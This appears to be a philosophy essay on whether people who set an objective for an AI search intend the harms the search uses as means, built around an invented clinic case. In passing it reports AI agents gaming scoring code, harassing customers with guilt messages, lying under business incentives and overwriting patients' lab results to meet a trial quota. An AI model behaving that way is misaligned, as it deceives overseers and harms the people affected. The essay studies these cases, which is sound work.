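# Intending and Foreseeing the Outcomes of a Delegated Search

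## Setting an objective and leaving the means to a search

People often delegate a task by stating the result they want and leaving the means to someone else. They now delegate many such tasks to AI systems. A person names a goal, such as lower costs or a shorter queue, and the system searches for a plan that reaches it. The plan may work in a way the person never considered, and it may harm people. Moral philosophy and criminal law commonly treat harm that someone intended differently from harm that someone only brought about, and it is not obvious which kind this is. In the standard cases of intention, a person carries out a plan they already have in mind, whereas a person who delegates a search has only the goal in mind, and the system finds the plan later.

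Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal, and they study how a principal can set incentives for an agent whose actions are hard to observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats specifying an AI system's objective as a closely related problem. In a delegated search, the principal sets an objective, which is the measure used to score candidate plans, and gives the task to a search. A search is any process that generates candidate plans and keeps those that score well, including an AI agent's planning.

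### How a search finds a plan

The textbook section *4.8 Optimization* defines an optimisation problem by a set of variables and their possible values, an objective function that gives a number to every complete choice of values, and a rule for which number is best, typically the lowest or the highest. For a clinic, the variables might be the opening hours, the number of nurses on each shift and the steps in the booking process, and each complete choice of values is a candidate plan. By this definition, two plans with the same number are equally good, even if they treat people very differently.

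A computer can score every candidate when there are few of them, but otherwise it has to explore. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with the puzzle of finding the network of 50 points that has the most links but contains no triangle and no closed loop of four links. A simple search starts from a random network, adds or removes a link, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats this until no small change helps. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system tested in the paper, searches in a similar way through computer programs. A language model takes some of the better programs found so far and writes variants of them. An evaluator, a piece of code that the user typically supplies, runs and scores each variant, and the high-scoring ones are used in the next round. Across 67 mathematical problems, this procedure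 matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

The user's wishes can affect the search when candidates are proposed and again when they are selected. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. Each user supplied a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluation function. The statement and the starting program influence which candidates the language model proposes, but the scores from the evaluation function decide which candidates survive. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) likewise describes AlphaEvolve as optimising whatever the scoring program measures. A consideration that the score omits therefore carries no weight in the selection, though it may still have some influence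 earlier if the language model happens not to propose candidates that violate it.

Searches exploit loopholes for the same reason. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit imprecise scoring code instead of solving the problem. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its "length". This is usually called specification gaming, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes as satisfying the literal objective but not its intent.

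A search can also push what its objective omits to an extreme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that this will often happen when a system optimises only some variables. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) contains a proof of one version of this. Suppose a person values L features of the world, the objective rises with only J of them (J < L), and the features compete for resources. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every feature missing from the objective is at its minimum there, because the search could have traded any remaining amount for a higher score. An optimisation may never settle, in which case the result does not apply. The post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, which quotes Russell, adds that the warning is less obviously right when the objective calls only for plausible values of a variable, rather than an extreme such as the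 lowest possible waiting time.

### Wiener's warning

The worry goes back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can produce things people did not put into them, contrary to popular belief. His evidence was that programs that learned to play checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training, using tactics nobody had foreseen.

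Wiener then gave two examples of how pursuing a stated purpose can do harm. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200, and the money arrives as consolation for his son's death in a factory accident. If people cannot usefully interrupt a machine because its action is too fast and irrevocable, Wiener wrote, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not just something that resembles it.

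This advice is about getting what one wants, and it leaves open how the person who chose the purpose is related to the result. The unsold bottles and the son's death are both unwelcome, but the bottles pile up because the factory makes too many, while the death is the means by which the wish comes true.

### An agent told to reduce cancellations

A recent example has the same structure as the story of the talisman. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, a paper on tracing harmful AI agents to the accounts behind them, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) imagine a customer-retention agent instructed to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until they amount to harassment. Chocron and colleagues class this as "unintentional harm", which they define as harm from an agent whose operator does not seek the harmful outcome, and they treat the operator's responsibility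 as a separate question. The definition suits their purpose, since an operator who did not seek the harm is unlikely to be hiding from investigators. But it assumes that people intend only what they seek, which is harder to accept when the agent met its objective by causing the harm.

Some evidence suggests that a search could find such messages. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a polite farewell from the chatbot, and 42 seconds after it pleaded that it existed solely for them and needed them. The guilt that people reported did not explain the difference. The experiment measured time in the chat, not cancellations, and in a further experiment such tactics raised people's stated intention to quit the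 app. A search that maximizes minutes in the chat could therefore choose messages that a search minimizing cancellations over a year would reject.

The objective alone also does not determine the means. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) describes a financial service in which an AI agent took over choosing customer messages, and people unsubscribed 21% less often than under the older rule-based system. The apparent reason was better targeting and pacing, which is a harmless way to keep subscribers.

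How often a search uses dishonest or prohibited means depends heavily on which system does the searching. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 language models as customer-service agents in eight settings, including subscription cancellation. Each model had a business objective that favoured the company and no instruction to lie. After checking that the models knew what the customer was owed, the researchers found that some made no false claims, while the worst made them in about 54% of conversations. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, found a similar spread even where the instructions stated the limits. Their 12 models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints to reach a performance target at rates ranging from 0% to 62.8% of runs. In one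 run, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, so it overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others to make them appear eligible.

### The clinic

A simpler case, also invented, makes the issue clearer. A clinic has 100 patients on a typical day. Eighty have routine complaints and wait 20 minutes each, and the other 20 have complex complaints and wait 60 minutes each. The average wait is (80 × 20 + 20 × 60) / 100, or 28 minutes. The manager asks an AI system to find the plan with the lowest average wait and put it into effect. Two candidate plans stand out.

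| | 80 routine patients | 20 complex cases | Average wait | What the score omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 28 minutes | |
| Plan A: add an evening shift | 16 minutes | 48 minutes | 22.4 minutes | Nurses lose free evenings |
| Plan B: make booking laborious | 18 minutes | Give up | 18 minutes | 20 people go unseen; complaints rise |

Under plan B, the booking form demands a full medical history and a record of every earlier referral. Patients with routine complaints complete it, but those with complex conditions give up. The search selects plan B because 18 is less than 22.4. The manager wanted a better service and had never thought of driving anyone away, and learns what the plan involves only after the new form is in use.

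The choice depends on which patients the average includes. A patient who never arrives has no waiting time, so the average leaves out the 20 who give up. If each of them had been counted as a 60-minute wait, plan B would have averaged (80 × 18 + 20 × 60) / 100, or 26.4 minutes, and plan A would have scored better.

Plan B has two unwelcome results, one a means and the other a side effect. A means is something in a plan that helps to bring about the objective. A side effect is something the plan causes that does not help to bring it about. We can tell which is which by recalculating the average without each result. If the 20 complex cases had struggled through the form and come anyway, the clinic would have been as crowded as before and the average would have stayed at 28 minutes. Leaving them out of the sum lowers the average to 20, and the staff time freed by their departure lowers it to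 18, so their departure is a means. If nobody had complained, the average would still have been 18, so the complaints are a side effect.

Side effects of this kind already occur. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another person from a waitlist while exploring a booking system for a user. When the user asked it to undo the action, the agent reported that it could not restore the place. Nothing in the account suggests that the removal served the user's request. The clinic case is harder because the departure of the 20 patients does serve the manager's request. Their departure is a means in the plan, but that does not settle whether it is also the manager's means.

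### What the manager knew and wanted

The answer may depend on the manager's state of mind when setting the objective. A principal can stand to an outcome, such as the departure of the 20 patients, in at least five ways:

- Aimed at: the manager wants the complex cases gone, either for its own sake or because the average will fall without them.
- Foreseen: the manager does not want them to leave but expects that they will, and goes ahead.
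- Known as a risk: it occurs to the manager that the search might find a plan that drives patients away. The manager does not expect this and starts the search anyway.
- Foreseeable but unforeseen: the thought never occurs to the manager, although a little reflection on how averages work would have prompted it.
- Unforeseeable: no reasonable amount of thought or inquiry beforehand would have brought the outcome to light.

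Aiming concerns what the manager is trying to achieve, while the other entries describe what the manager knew or could have known. The categories can therefore overlap. A manager might aim to get rid of the complex cases while thinking the attempt will probably fail.

The manager in the story did not foresee the departure, but it may still have been foreseeable. Bäuerle and colleagues, writing about AlphaEvolve, call loopholes of this sort notoriously hard to foresee, yet they also found that an automatic check for known patterns caught common ones before a search began. A manager might be able to predict that some plan will game the average without being able to predict that it will involve the booking form. A manager who has read the results of Li and colleagues has reason to see a risk that another manager would miss.

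### Three possible answers

Suppose the manager set the objective without thinking of the departure, and the search found a plan that used the departure as the means. One answer is that the manager intended the departure. On this view, the intention to reach the lowest average extends to whatever means the search finds, much as if plan B had been the manager's own idea. The tests that philosophers use for intention would have to allow for means that the person never had in mind. Moral principles that are stricter about harm as a means than as a side effect, such as the doctrine of double effect, would then apply to the manager in full.

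Another answer is that the manager merely caused the patients to leave. On this view, choosing the objective contributed to their departure, as buying the software did, but the manager was not trying to drive them away. The manager could still be blamed, because people are responsible for harm they cause through carelessness, and asking only for an average may have been very careless. The fault would lie in how the manager chose the objective or checked the plan, not in any intention to exclude the sick.

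It is also possible that neither description fits. The manager did not aim at the departure, but is connected to it by more than cause and effect. The manager's choice also caused the complaints, but only the departure entered the plan because it served the manager's objective. Anyone who gives this answer has to explain the extra connection. It might be something like intention but weaker, or an aim that belongs first to the search and to the manager only through delegation. They also have to say how much blame the connection carries, and whether that changes if the manager saw the risk.

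## What makes an outcome intended

Choosing between these answers requires an account of what it is to intend an outcome. Philosophers have proposed several, and each yields a test. The tests are easiest to compare if we imagine a manager who, unlike the one in the story, reads plan B in full before approving it. This manager sees that the long booking form will drive away the complex cases, that the average wait will fall as a result, and that people will complain. The manager approves the plan anyway, to reduce the average wait.

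### Answering the question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table may explain that a noise startled them, but the noise was not their reason for knocking it off. The question also doesn't apply if the person can truthfully reply, "I did not know I was doing that." O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social", and anyone at the clinic could ask the manager this question.

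Whether someone acted intentionally depends on how we describe the action. In an example from Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man has a reason for flipping the switch but none for alerting the prowler, even though he did both with the same movement of his hand. So even if the manager intentionally approved plan B, we still have to ask separately whether the manager intentionally drove patients away and whether the manager intentionally provoked complaints.

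Anscombe orders the descriptions of an intentional action so that each gives the intention behind the one before it. In her example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to refill a house's water supply, and refills it to poison the people inside. Similarly, the manager lengthens the form to make booking laborious, makes booking laborious to drive the complex cases away, and drives them away to lower the average. Provoking complaints is not part of this series, because the manager does nothing in order to provoke them and gains nothing from them.

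Anscombe also considers a pumper who knows that the water is poisonous but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." In her view, this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. The manager can say the same about the complaints, but that answer would not work for the departure of the complex cases. Anscombe holds that nobody can do one thing to bring about another while accepting that the other will not happen. A manager who understands plan B accepts that a longer form will not lower the average if the complex cases still come, so any honest explanation of the form has to mention those cases leaving.

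Anscombe also holds that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. She extends this to someone who directs a project without seeing it, which is close to the manager's position, and asks how this can be knowledge if nobody carries out the orders. The manager can say "I am driving the complex cases away" on the basis of having approved a plan to do so, but can learn only from the attendance figures whether those cases have gone.

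### Desires, beliefs and causes

Anscombe was among the writers who denied that a reason explains an action by causing it. In an essay first published in 1963, Davidson argued that it does. He called the reason for which someone acts a primary reason, made up of a belief and a "pro attitude", a broad term that covers desires, moral views, social conventions and passing fancies. More exactly, R is a primary reason for doing A, under the description d, only if R combines a pro attitude towards actions that have some property with a belief that A, under that description, has that property. The primary reason must also cause the action.

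The causal requirement matters because people can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, describes a teacher who fails an essay by a student called Pat. The teacher knows that the grade will hurt Pat and, after an annoying term, is glad of it. But the teacher gives the grade because the essay deserves it, so Pat's distress is only a welcome side effect.

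By this test, a person intends an outcome if they act because they want it, as an end or as a means, and believe the action might produce it. The manager chose plan B because they wanted a lower average and believed the plan would lower it by driving the complex cases away, so they intended the departure of those cases as a means. They did not intend the complaints, because no desire for complaints contributed to the choice. Even a manager who would welcome complaints, perhaps because they might persuade someone to pay for more nurses, does not intend them unless that hope contributed to the choice.

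Much depends here on the word "because", which Duff interprets without having to settle the argument about causes. A person acts because of a desire and a belief if the person would not have acted without them, and would have switched to any other action that seemed a much more efficient way to get the same result. A manager who learned that the complex cases would complete any form, however long, would drop plan B. The test seems to fail when someone has more than one sufficient reason, such as a person who returns a lost wallet for the reward but would have returned it anyway. Duff replies that such a person wants the reward or the return of the property, and that the test works once we describe the desire fully.

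A movement is not intentional merely because an intention caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and whose intention makes them so nervous that they start shaking involuntarily. The intention causes the shaking in the wrong way, and philosophers disagree about whether the right way can be specified in general. This problem doesn't arise at the clinic, where the manager compares the plans and picks one.

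Davidson came to think that his account had left out intending to do something later. He had expected this to be simple to explain once he had explained acting with an intention, but he found it the hardest part of the subject and, in the end, the most basic. A person can intend to review a book before opening it, when there is no action yet for a desire and a belief to cause.

### Intentions as parts of plans

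Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from these intentions for the future. People settle on plans in advance and use them to coordinate their actions over time and with other people. For Bratman, an intention is typically an element of such a plan. It is a state of mind that he does not reduce to desires and beliefs, and we can recognise it by its role in what the person later thinks and does.

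Bratman's example is a runner who intends to run a marathon and expects to wear down a pair of sneakers. The runner also intends to reach the track by 9 a.m., and so works out how to get there and keeps track of the route on the way. The runner does not look for a way to wear down the sneakers, or adjust the running to make sure they wear down. Bratman adds that a runner might watch the state of the sneakers to judge the distance covered, and still not intend to wear them down. Guidance of this kind is therefore not proof of an intention, though its absence suggests that there is none.

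Intentions also constrain one another. Bratman holds that, other things being equal, it is irrational to have intentions that could not all succeed if one's beliefs were true. Desires don't have to fit together in this way. He can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today without being irrational, even though he knows there is time for only one.

The manager's attitude to the departure of people with complex cases fits this description. If they turned out to be more persistent than expected, the manager would have to find another obstacle or give up the plan. The manager would also have to rule out a helpline that guided them through the form. By contrast, the manager does not look for ways to produce complaints, and can hire someone to placate the people who complain without affecting the average.

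The consistency requirement only partly distinguishes the intended departure from the expected complaints. A manager who is sure that complaints will come cannot consistently intend that there be none, so an expected side effect also limits what someone can intend. But the manager could look for a way to prevent the complaints while keeping plan B, whereas preventing the departure would defeat the plan.

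### What would count as failure

Duff proposes a shorter test, the "test of failure", which he applies to criminal cases. By this test, a person intends the results that had to occur for her action to succeed in her own eyes. Mrs Hyam poured petrol through the letterbox of Mrs Booth's house and set it alight to frighten Mrs Booth into leaving town. She foresaw that people in the house were likely to die or be injured. Her action would have failed at least in part if the house had not caught fire or if Mrs Booth had felt no fear, but it would not have failed at all if everyone had escaped unhurt. She therefore intended the fire and the fear, but not the deaths.

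For the informed manager, plan B fails if the complex cases come anyway, because the average then stays the same. The plan still succeeds completely if nobody complains. The manager therefore intended the departure but not the complaints.

Duff argues that we have to apply the test in light of what the person believed when acting, because otherwise it can give the wrong answer when someone reaches the goal by luck. Suppose a swindler writes to Pat posing as a poor widow, and Pat sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The swindler has the money, so the failure of the deception seems not to matter, and the test appears to show that the swindler never intended to deceive anyone. But the swindler wrote the letter believing that only deception would bring in the money. Likewise, suppose that the complex cases all struggled through the form, but the average fell because a flu outbreak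 had ended. The manager would have reached the goal, but had still relied on their leaving when approving the plan.

This reply leads Duff to recognise "either-or" intentions. If the swindler thought there was a real chance that Pat would pay out of kindness, and relied on it, he may have intended to get money with a letter that would either deceive Pat or move her. A manager might expect the form to reduce waiting either by putting people off or by giving doctors better notes, so that appointments run faster. The manager then intends to lower the average wait in one of these two ways, and the plan can succeed without anyone leaving.

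### Where the tests disagree

The tests agree about the informed manager, which is an easy case. One difference between them is how confident the person has to be. Suppose the manager doubts that a form will deter people who badly need a doctor, but tries it, and it works. Bratman takes from Davidson the example of a typist who presses hard to make ten carbon copies while doubting that all ten will come out. If they do, the typist made ten copies intentionally, without having known it at the time. Duff requires only that the person believe there is some chance of success. Anscombe requires knowledge, which looks too strong for such cases. Her defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that a person can be doing something they will never complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may truly be crossing the road when a car hits them at the kerb. Similarly, the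 typist might know "I am making ten copies" without knowing that there will be ten, although the doubt makes even this an odd thing to claim.

The tests also differ over the smaller parts of a plan. A skilled basketball player knows that a jump shot requires stopping on the left foot. Bratman thinks the player may intend only the shot, because people plan at a level of detail that suits their skills. The player seems to intend the stop as well by Duff's test, because the player believes the shot would fail without it.

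Bratman's point gives weak support to a manager who has just read plan B and claims to have intended only a lower average. The player stops on one foot as part of a practised movement and need not think about it, but the manager had to think about the departure to see why the plan would work. The case would be harder if the manager approved such plans every morning and no longer considered how they worked.

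### Intended, or only done intentionally

One can accept that the manager did not intend the complaints and still say that the manager provoked them intentionally. Philosophers disagree about this, even about the same example. Anscombe thinks that the pumper who does not care about the poison is not poisoning the household intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pumper who keeps going after learning of the poison does poison the household intentionally, though without intending or desiring the harm.

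Bratman also separates what a person intends from what the person does intentionally. If the sneakers are a family heirloom, and the runner notices during the race that they are wearing out, he thinks we would say that the runner wore them down intentionally, even though the runner's plans still contain no intention to damage them. Bratman explains the difference by what we use the two ideas for. We call actions intentional partly to identify what people are responsible for, and not wanting a foreseen harm does not excuse someone from responsibility for it. We ascribe intentions to explain how people reason and act. If we ascribed an intention wherever we wanted to hold someone responsible, we would credit people with intentions that play no part in their reasoning.

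The opposing position is the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. The view is appealing because someone who intentionally starts a car must intend something, and it is natural to suppose that they intend to start the car.

Bratman's argument against it uses two video games. In each, the player steers a missile towards a target. The player is ambidextrous and plays both games at once, one with each hand. There is a reward for hitting either target, but the player knows that the games are linked so that it is impossible to hit both. If both missiles are about to strike, the machines shut down. Both targets are difficult, so the player tries for each, and hits target 1. The argument then runs as follows:

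1. The player hits target 1 intentionally, having wanted to hit it, watched it while steering, and succeeded through skill.
2. If the Simple View is true, the player therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. The player tried equally hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts. Anyone who intended to hit target 1 in this situation also intended to hit target 2.
4. The player knows that hitting both is impossible, so a player with both intentions would be irrational.
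5. The player is not irrational, because trying for both is a sensible way to raise the chance of a reward.

So the player does not have both intentions. Since there is no more reason to attribute one intention to the player than the other, the player has neither. Yet the player hits target 1 intentionally, so the Simple View must be false. Bratman suggests that the player intends something weaker, such as to try to hit each target.

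A defender of the Simple View can deny that such intentions would be irrational. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this reply, consistency among intentions is usually desirable, but other considerations can outweigh it. The player has a good reason to aim at both targets, so it makes sense to intend to hit each while hoping to hit one. The philosopher Hugh McCann adds that Bratman's alternative multiplies states that resemble intention but are not quite intention.

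Bratman anticipated part of this, arguing that the player needs only to try for each target, so intending to hit both would gain nothing. Whether his argument is convincing depends on what counts as an intention. If an intention is whatever guides a person's efforts, the player seems to intend both hits. If the person must also be able to build further plans on it, the player intends neither, since nobody who understood the game would plan on hitting both.

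The player in the video-game argument wants to hit each target, so the argument does not directly concern side effects. Bratman relies on the runner to extend the distinction to them. A supporter of the Simple View could answer that the runner wears down the sneakers knowingly but not intentionally, much as Anscombe says of the pumper. On this view, the manager provoked the complaints knowingly, but neither intended them nor provoked them intentionally. The two sides disagree about the word "intentionally", but both can agree that the manager did not intend the complaints.

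### Having the outcome in mind

All four accounts require an intended outcome to figure somehow in the person's thinking. Anscombe's question does not apply to someone who did not know what they were doing. Davidson requires a belief about the action, Bratman looks for a role in the person's plans, and Duff judges failure by what the person believed. A person can want a result and cause it without intending it. Duff imagines going for a walk, wishing to meet Pat, and meeting her on a path where he had no idea she might be. His walk led to the meeting he wanted, but he did not take the walk intending to meet her.

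People who use AI systems can easily be in this position. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney describe a man who draws a robot and has an AI tool add an arm. He can explain why he is drawing a robot, but when asked why he shaded the arm as he did, he can only say that the AI rendered it that way. The manager in the original story, who saw plan B only after it was in use, could explain wanting a shorter average wait but would have no better answer about the booking form.

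However, that manager did have the thought of adopting whichever plan had the lowest average, and Plan B fits that description. Intentions never specify everything. Davidson points out that someone who wants to turn on a light does not want to do it at one exact moment or in one exact way. Any of indefinitely many actions would satisfy the desire.

But a person who intends something under a general description may not intend the particular thing that fits it. Bratman imagines a person who shoots at a single target, knowing that it is either target 1 or target 2 but unable to see the label on the back. The shooter hits it, and it turns out to be target 1. Bratman finds it plausible that the shooter intentionally hit one of the two targets but did not intentionally hit target 1. The shooter at least knew what the two possibilities were, whereas the manager had not thought of plan B.

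## Foreseen side effects and oblique intention

All the tests in the last section imply that the informed manager did not intend the complaints, although the manager expected them. An older tradition in ethics and law counts some or all expected outcomes as intended. The difference matters to anyone who delegates a search, because people often expect some harm from a search without wanting any.

### Bentham and Sidgwick

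Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, distinguished two ways in which an outcome can be intentional. It is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes of the person's act. It is obliquely intentional if the person had it in mind and thought it likely to follow, but that prospect was not one of the causes. Direct intention covers both ends and means. For the informed manager, the lower average and the departure of the complex cases are directly intentional, and the complaints are obliquely intentional.

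Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. Suppose Tyrrel aims at a stag and does not want to kill the king, but sees that he is as likely to kill the king as the stag. If he shoots anyway and the king dies, he has killed the king intentionally, but obliquely. If he never thought of the king's death, or thought there was no danger of it, the killing is unintentional. Bentham requires only that the outcome seem likely, whereas later writers generally reserve "oblique intention" for side effects that a person foresees as certain or nearly certain.

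In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick thought it best for exact moral or legal discussion to treat all the consequences a person foresees as certain or probable as intended. His reason was that people cannot escape responsibility for a bad consequence they foresaw by pleading that they did not desire it, either for itself or as a means. He treated desire separately, as motive. A man who commits perjury to save a parent's life has a good motive, but his intention may still be wrong.

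But responsibility is weak evidence of intention. Careless people are responsible for harms they never foresaw, and Sidgwick does not count those harms as intended. Duff adds that people do not have to answer for everything they foresee. Someone who crosses a snow-covered lawn knows they will mark the snow, but it would be odd to say they marked it intentionally unless there was some reason to leave it unmarked. For Duff, calling a side effect intentional expresses a judgement that the person has to explain or justify it, and people can disagree about whether they do. An examiner who fails a bad thesis may deny having to justify the damage to the student's career, because an examiner's job is only to judge the work.

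Sidgwick also makes the stronger claim that people choose the undesired consequences along with the desired ones. If they do, it is harder to see how they could intend only part of what they chose.

### Choosing the whole package

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned this thought into a principle, which he called the diffusiveness of intention. As Duff quotes it, if a rational person acts with the intention of bringing about p, and believes that by bringing about p they will bring about p and q, then they act with the intention of bringing about p and q. By this principle, a hunter who fires at a stag, knowing that the shot will also kill the king, intends both deaths.

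Chisholm concluded only that the king's death is part of what the hunter intends, not that the hunter intends it taken alone. Boyle and Sullivan (1977), in *The diffusiveness of intention principle*, contrast this with Sidgwick's position, on which the hunter simply intends the king's death. They also reject Chisholm's principle, using a case in which someone struggles against the consequence they foresee. The manager could be in that position if they had hired someone to placate patients before they complain. By Chisholm's principle, the manager would then intend a lower average together with complaints, while working against part of what they intend. Duff's remedy is to replace "and" with "despite", so that the manager intends to lower the average despite the complaints. This wording conveys that the manager knew about the complaints without suggesting that they were part of the aim.

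Bratman called the underlying difficulty the problem of the package deal. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces his example of two bombers who want to weaken the same enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried a great deal about the children but concluded that the damage to the enemy outweighs their deaths. Common sense suggests that only Terror Bomber intends to kill the children. Yet Strategic Bomber could either destroy the plant and kill the children or do neither, and he knowingly chose to do both.

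Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents the problem as three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

1. Rational side effects: a fully rational person can foresee an important side effect of an action without intending it.
2. Holistic decisions: if a fully rational person considers an important side effect and decides to act anyway, they decide to bring about the side effect as well.
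3. Decision to intention: people intend whatever they decide to do.

Strategic Bomber considered the children's deaths, so if decisions are holistic, he decided to kill the children. If people also intend whatever they decide to do, he intended to kill them. Giving up the idea of rational side effects would remove the conflict, but Rozeboom treats this as a last resort. It would mean that anyone who foresees a serious harm without intending it has made a mistake in reasoning. Only irrational people could then satisfy the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harms only if they are unintended.

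### Does a decision include the side effects?

Bratman thinks people have to decide holistically, by choosing between whole scenarios, to avoid the mistakes they make when they weigh harms one at a time. Suppose the manager values the shorter wait at 10 points and counts the complaints and the strain on receptionists as 6 points of harm each. Each harm is smaller than the benefit, but together they exceed it. A manager who compares each harm with the benefit and then forgets about it will approve a plan that does more harm than good.

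The example shows only that the manager has to add up the costs. Gilbert Harman, whose view Rozeboom discusses, held that a decision should contain just an end and the means to it. A person can keep track of the side effects through beliefs, which saves mental effort. A manager who believed the costs came to 12 would reject the plan without having to decide anything about complaints. Stewart Goetz reached a similar result by arguing that a decision includes only the features the person sees as reasons for the action, and the complaints are a reason against plan B.

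Rozeboom replies with the example of a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview but, because the choice makes him uncomfortable, he treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts rather than decides. Rozeboom argues that the father has not fully settled what to do, because he has not become willing to accept leaving the child there. Merely believing that a bad consequence will follow cannot make someone willing to accept it. Someone who discovers a serious bad consequence after making a decision immediately believes it will follow, and may start deliberating again for that very reason.

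This is a good argument that a rational person has to accept the costs they foresee, but it is less clear that accepting a cost amounts to deciding to bring it about. Rozeboom himself describes the attitude as akin to consent and says it need not include any commitment to producing the cost. The package argument needs a single meaning of "deciding" on which decisions are holistic and people intend everything they decide. If "deciding" covers this kind of consent, decisions are holistic, but there is little reason to think that people intend everything they decide. If it means forming an intention, people do intend everything they decide, but the father example no longer shows that decisions are holistic.

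### Does a person intend everything they decide?

Bratman accepts that people choose whole scenarios, but denies that they therefore intend every part, since choosing a scenario does not commit a person to pursuing everything in it. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, illustrates this with the case of Ben. A billionaire offers Ben $3 million to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben starts pumping, discovers that a family is inside, and reluctantly continues. Like Bratman's runner with the worn sneakers, he is not trying to bring about the side effect, and he could avoid it without giving up anything he intended.

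Bratman still has to explain why intentions leave out part of what a person has chosen. He answers that people's standing policies, such as a policy against killing innocent people, keep conflicting side effects out of their intentions. Rozeboom objects that this makes intention depend too much on policies. A manager with no policy about complaints would apparently intend them, even though the complaints would play the same role in the plan as they would for a manager who had one. Peet objects that a person who has a policy against killing and knowingly kills anyway has broken the policy, and that leaving the killing out of the intention does not make the person consistent.

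Rozeboom's own explanation begins earlier, during deliberation. To consider an option seriously, a person has to give it an end. A woman thinking of asking for the Fourth of July off to watch her son march in a parade already has a conditional intention that, if she decides to ask, she will do so in order to see the parade. She may also notice and welcome that her request will distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, but that does not make the distraction her end. Her decision takes in all the features she weighed, but her intention comes from the end she had given the option, so the two only partly overlap. Peet finds this hard to accept because it denies that intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning.

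Peet tries to keep all of the plausible claims by redefining an intention as a commitment to one thing rather than another. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them live. The manager intends to provoke complaints rather than give up plan B, but does not intend to provoke them rather than have contented patients. This fits how people talk, though "rather than" may mean only that the manager prefers one set of outcomes to another, which nobody disputes.

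Bratman's main point does not depend on his explanation in terms of policies. Ben and Strategic Bomber knowingly accept the deaths and are responsible for them, but neither does anything in order to bring them about. The package argument is therefore a better argument for responsibility than for intention.

### If intentions are beliefs

Some philosophers hold that an intention is a kind of belief, or something very like one. They build on Anscombe's idea that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. Paul (2011) argues in *Deviant Formal Causation* that such theories have trouble excluding foreseen side effects from what a person intends.

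Paul compares two versions of Anscombe's man at the pump, both gardeners who know the water is poisonous. One wants to kill the people in the house to bring about a change of government, and the other only wants to earn his pay. Both know, without observing themselves, that they are poisoning the household. If this knowledge determined what they intended, both would intend the poisoning.

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, answer that whether a belief is an intention depends on how the person arrives at it. Their example is Petra, who intends to fly to Paris and expects the flight to contribute to global warming. Her belief that she will fly is an intention because she holds it on the grounds that flying seems worthwhile, while her belief that she will contribute to warming is a prediction because she holds it on the evidence that flights do so. The paid gardener's belief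 about the poisoning is also a prediction, since it rests on evidence about the water.

Paul had anticipated this kind of answer. The paid gardener's knowledge of the poison is also a reason not to pump, so it belongs in his reasoning about what to do. If someone asked why he was poisoning the household, he could even answer, "In order to earn my pay." Marušić and Schwenkler reply that the gardener's practical reasoning still has an order of means and ends, and that the poisoning is not part of that order. Similarly, Petra buys a ticket as a means of getting to Paris, but she does not warm the planet as a means to anything. Van Miltenburg's *Practical Knowledge and Foreseen Side Effects* also defends Anscombe's followers and argues that a fuller account of practical knowledge avoids the problem.

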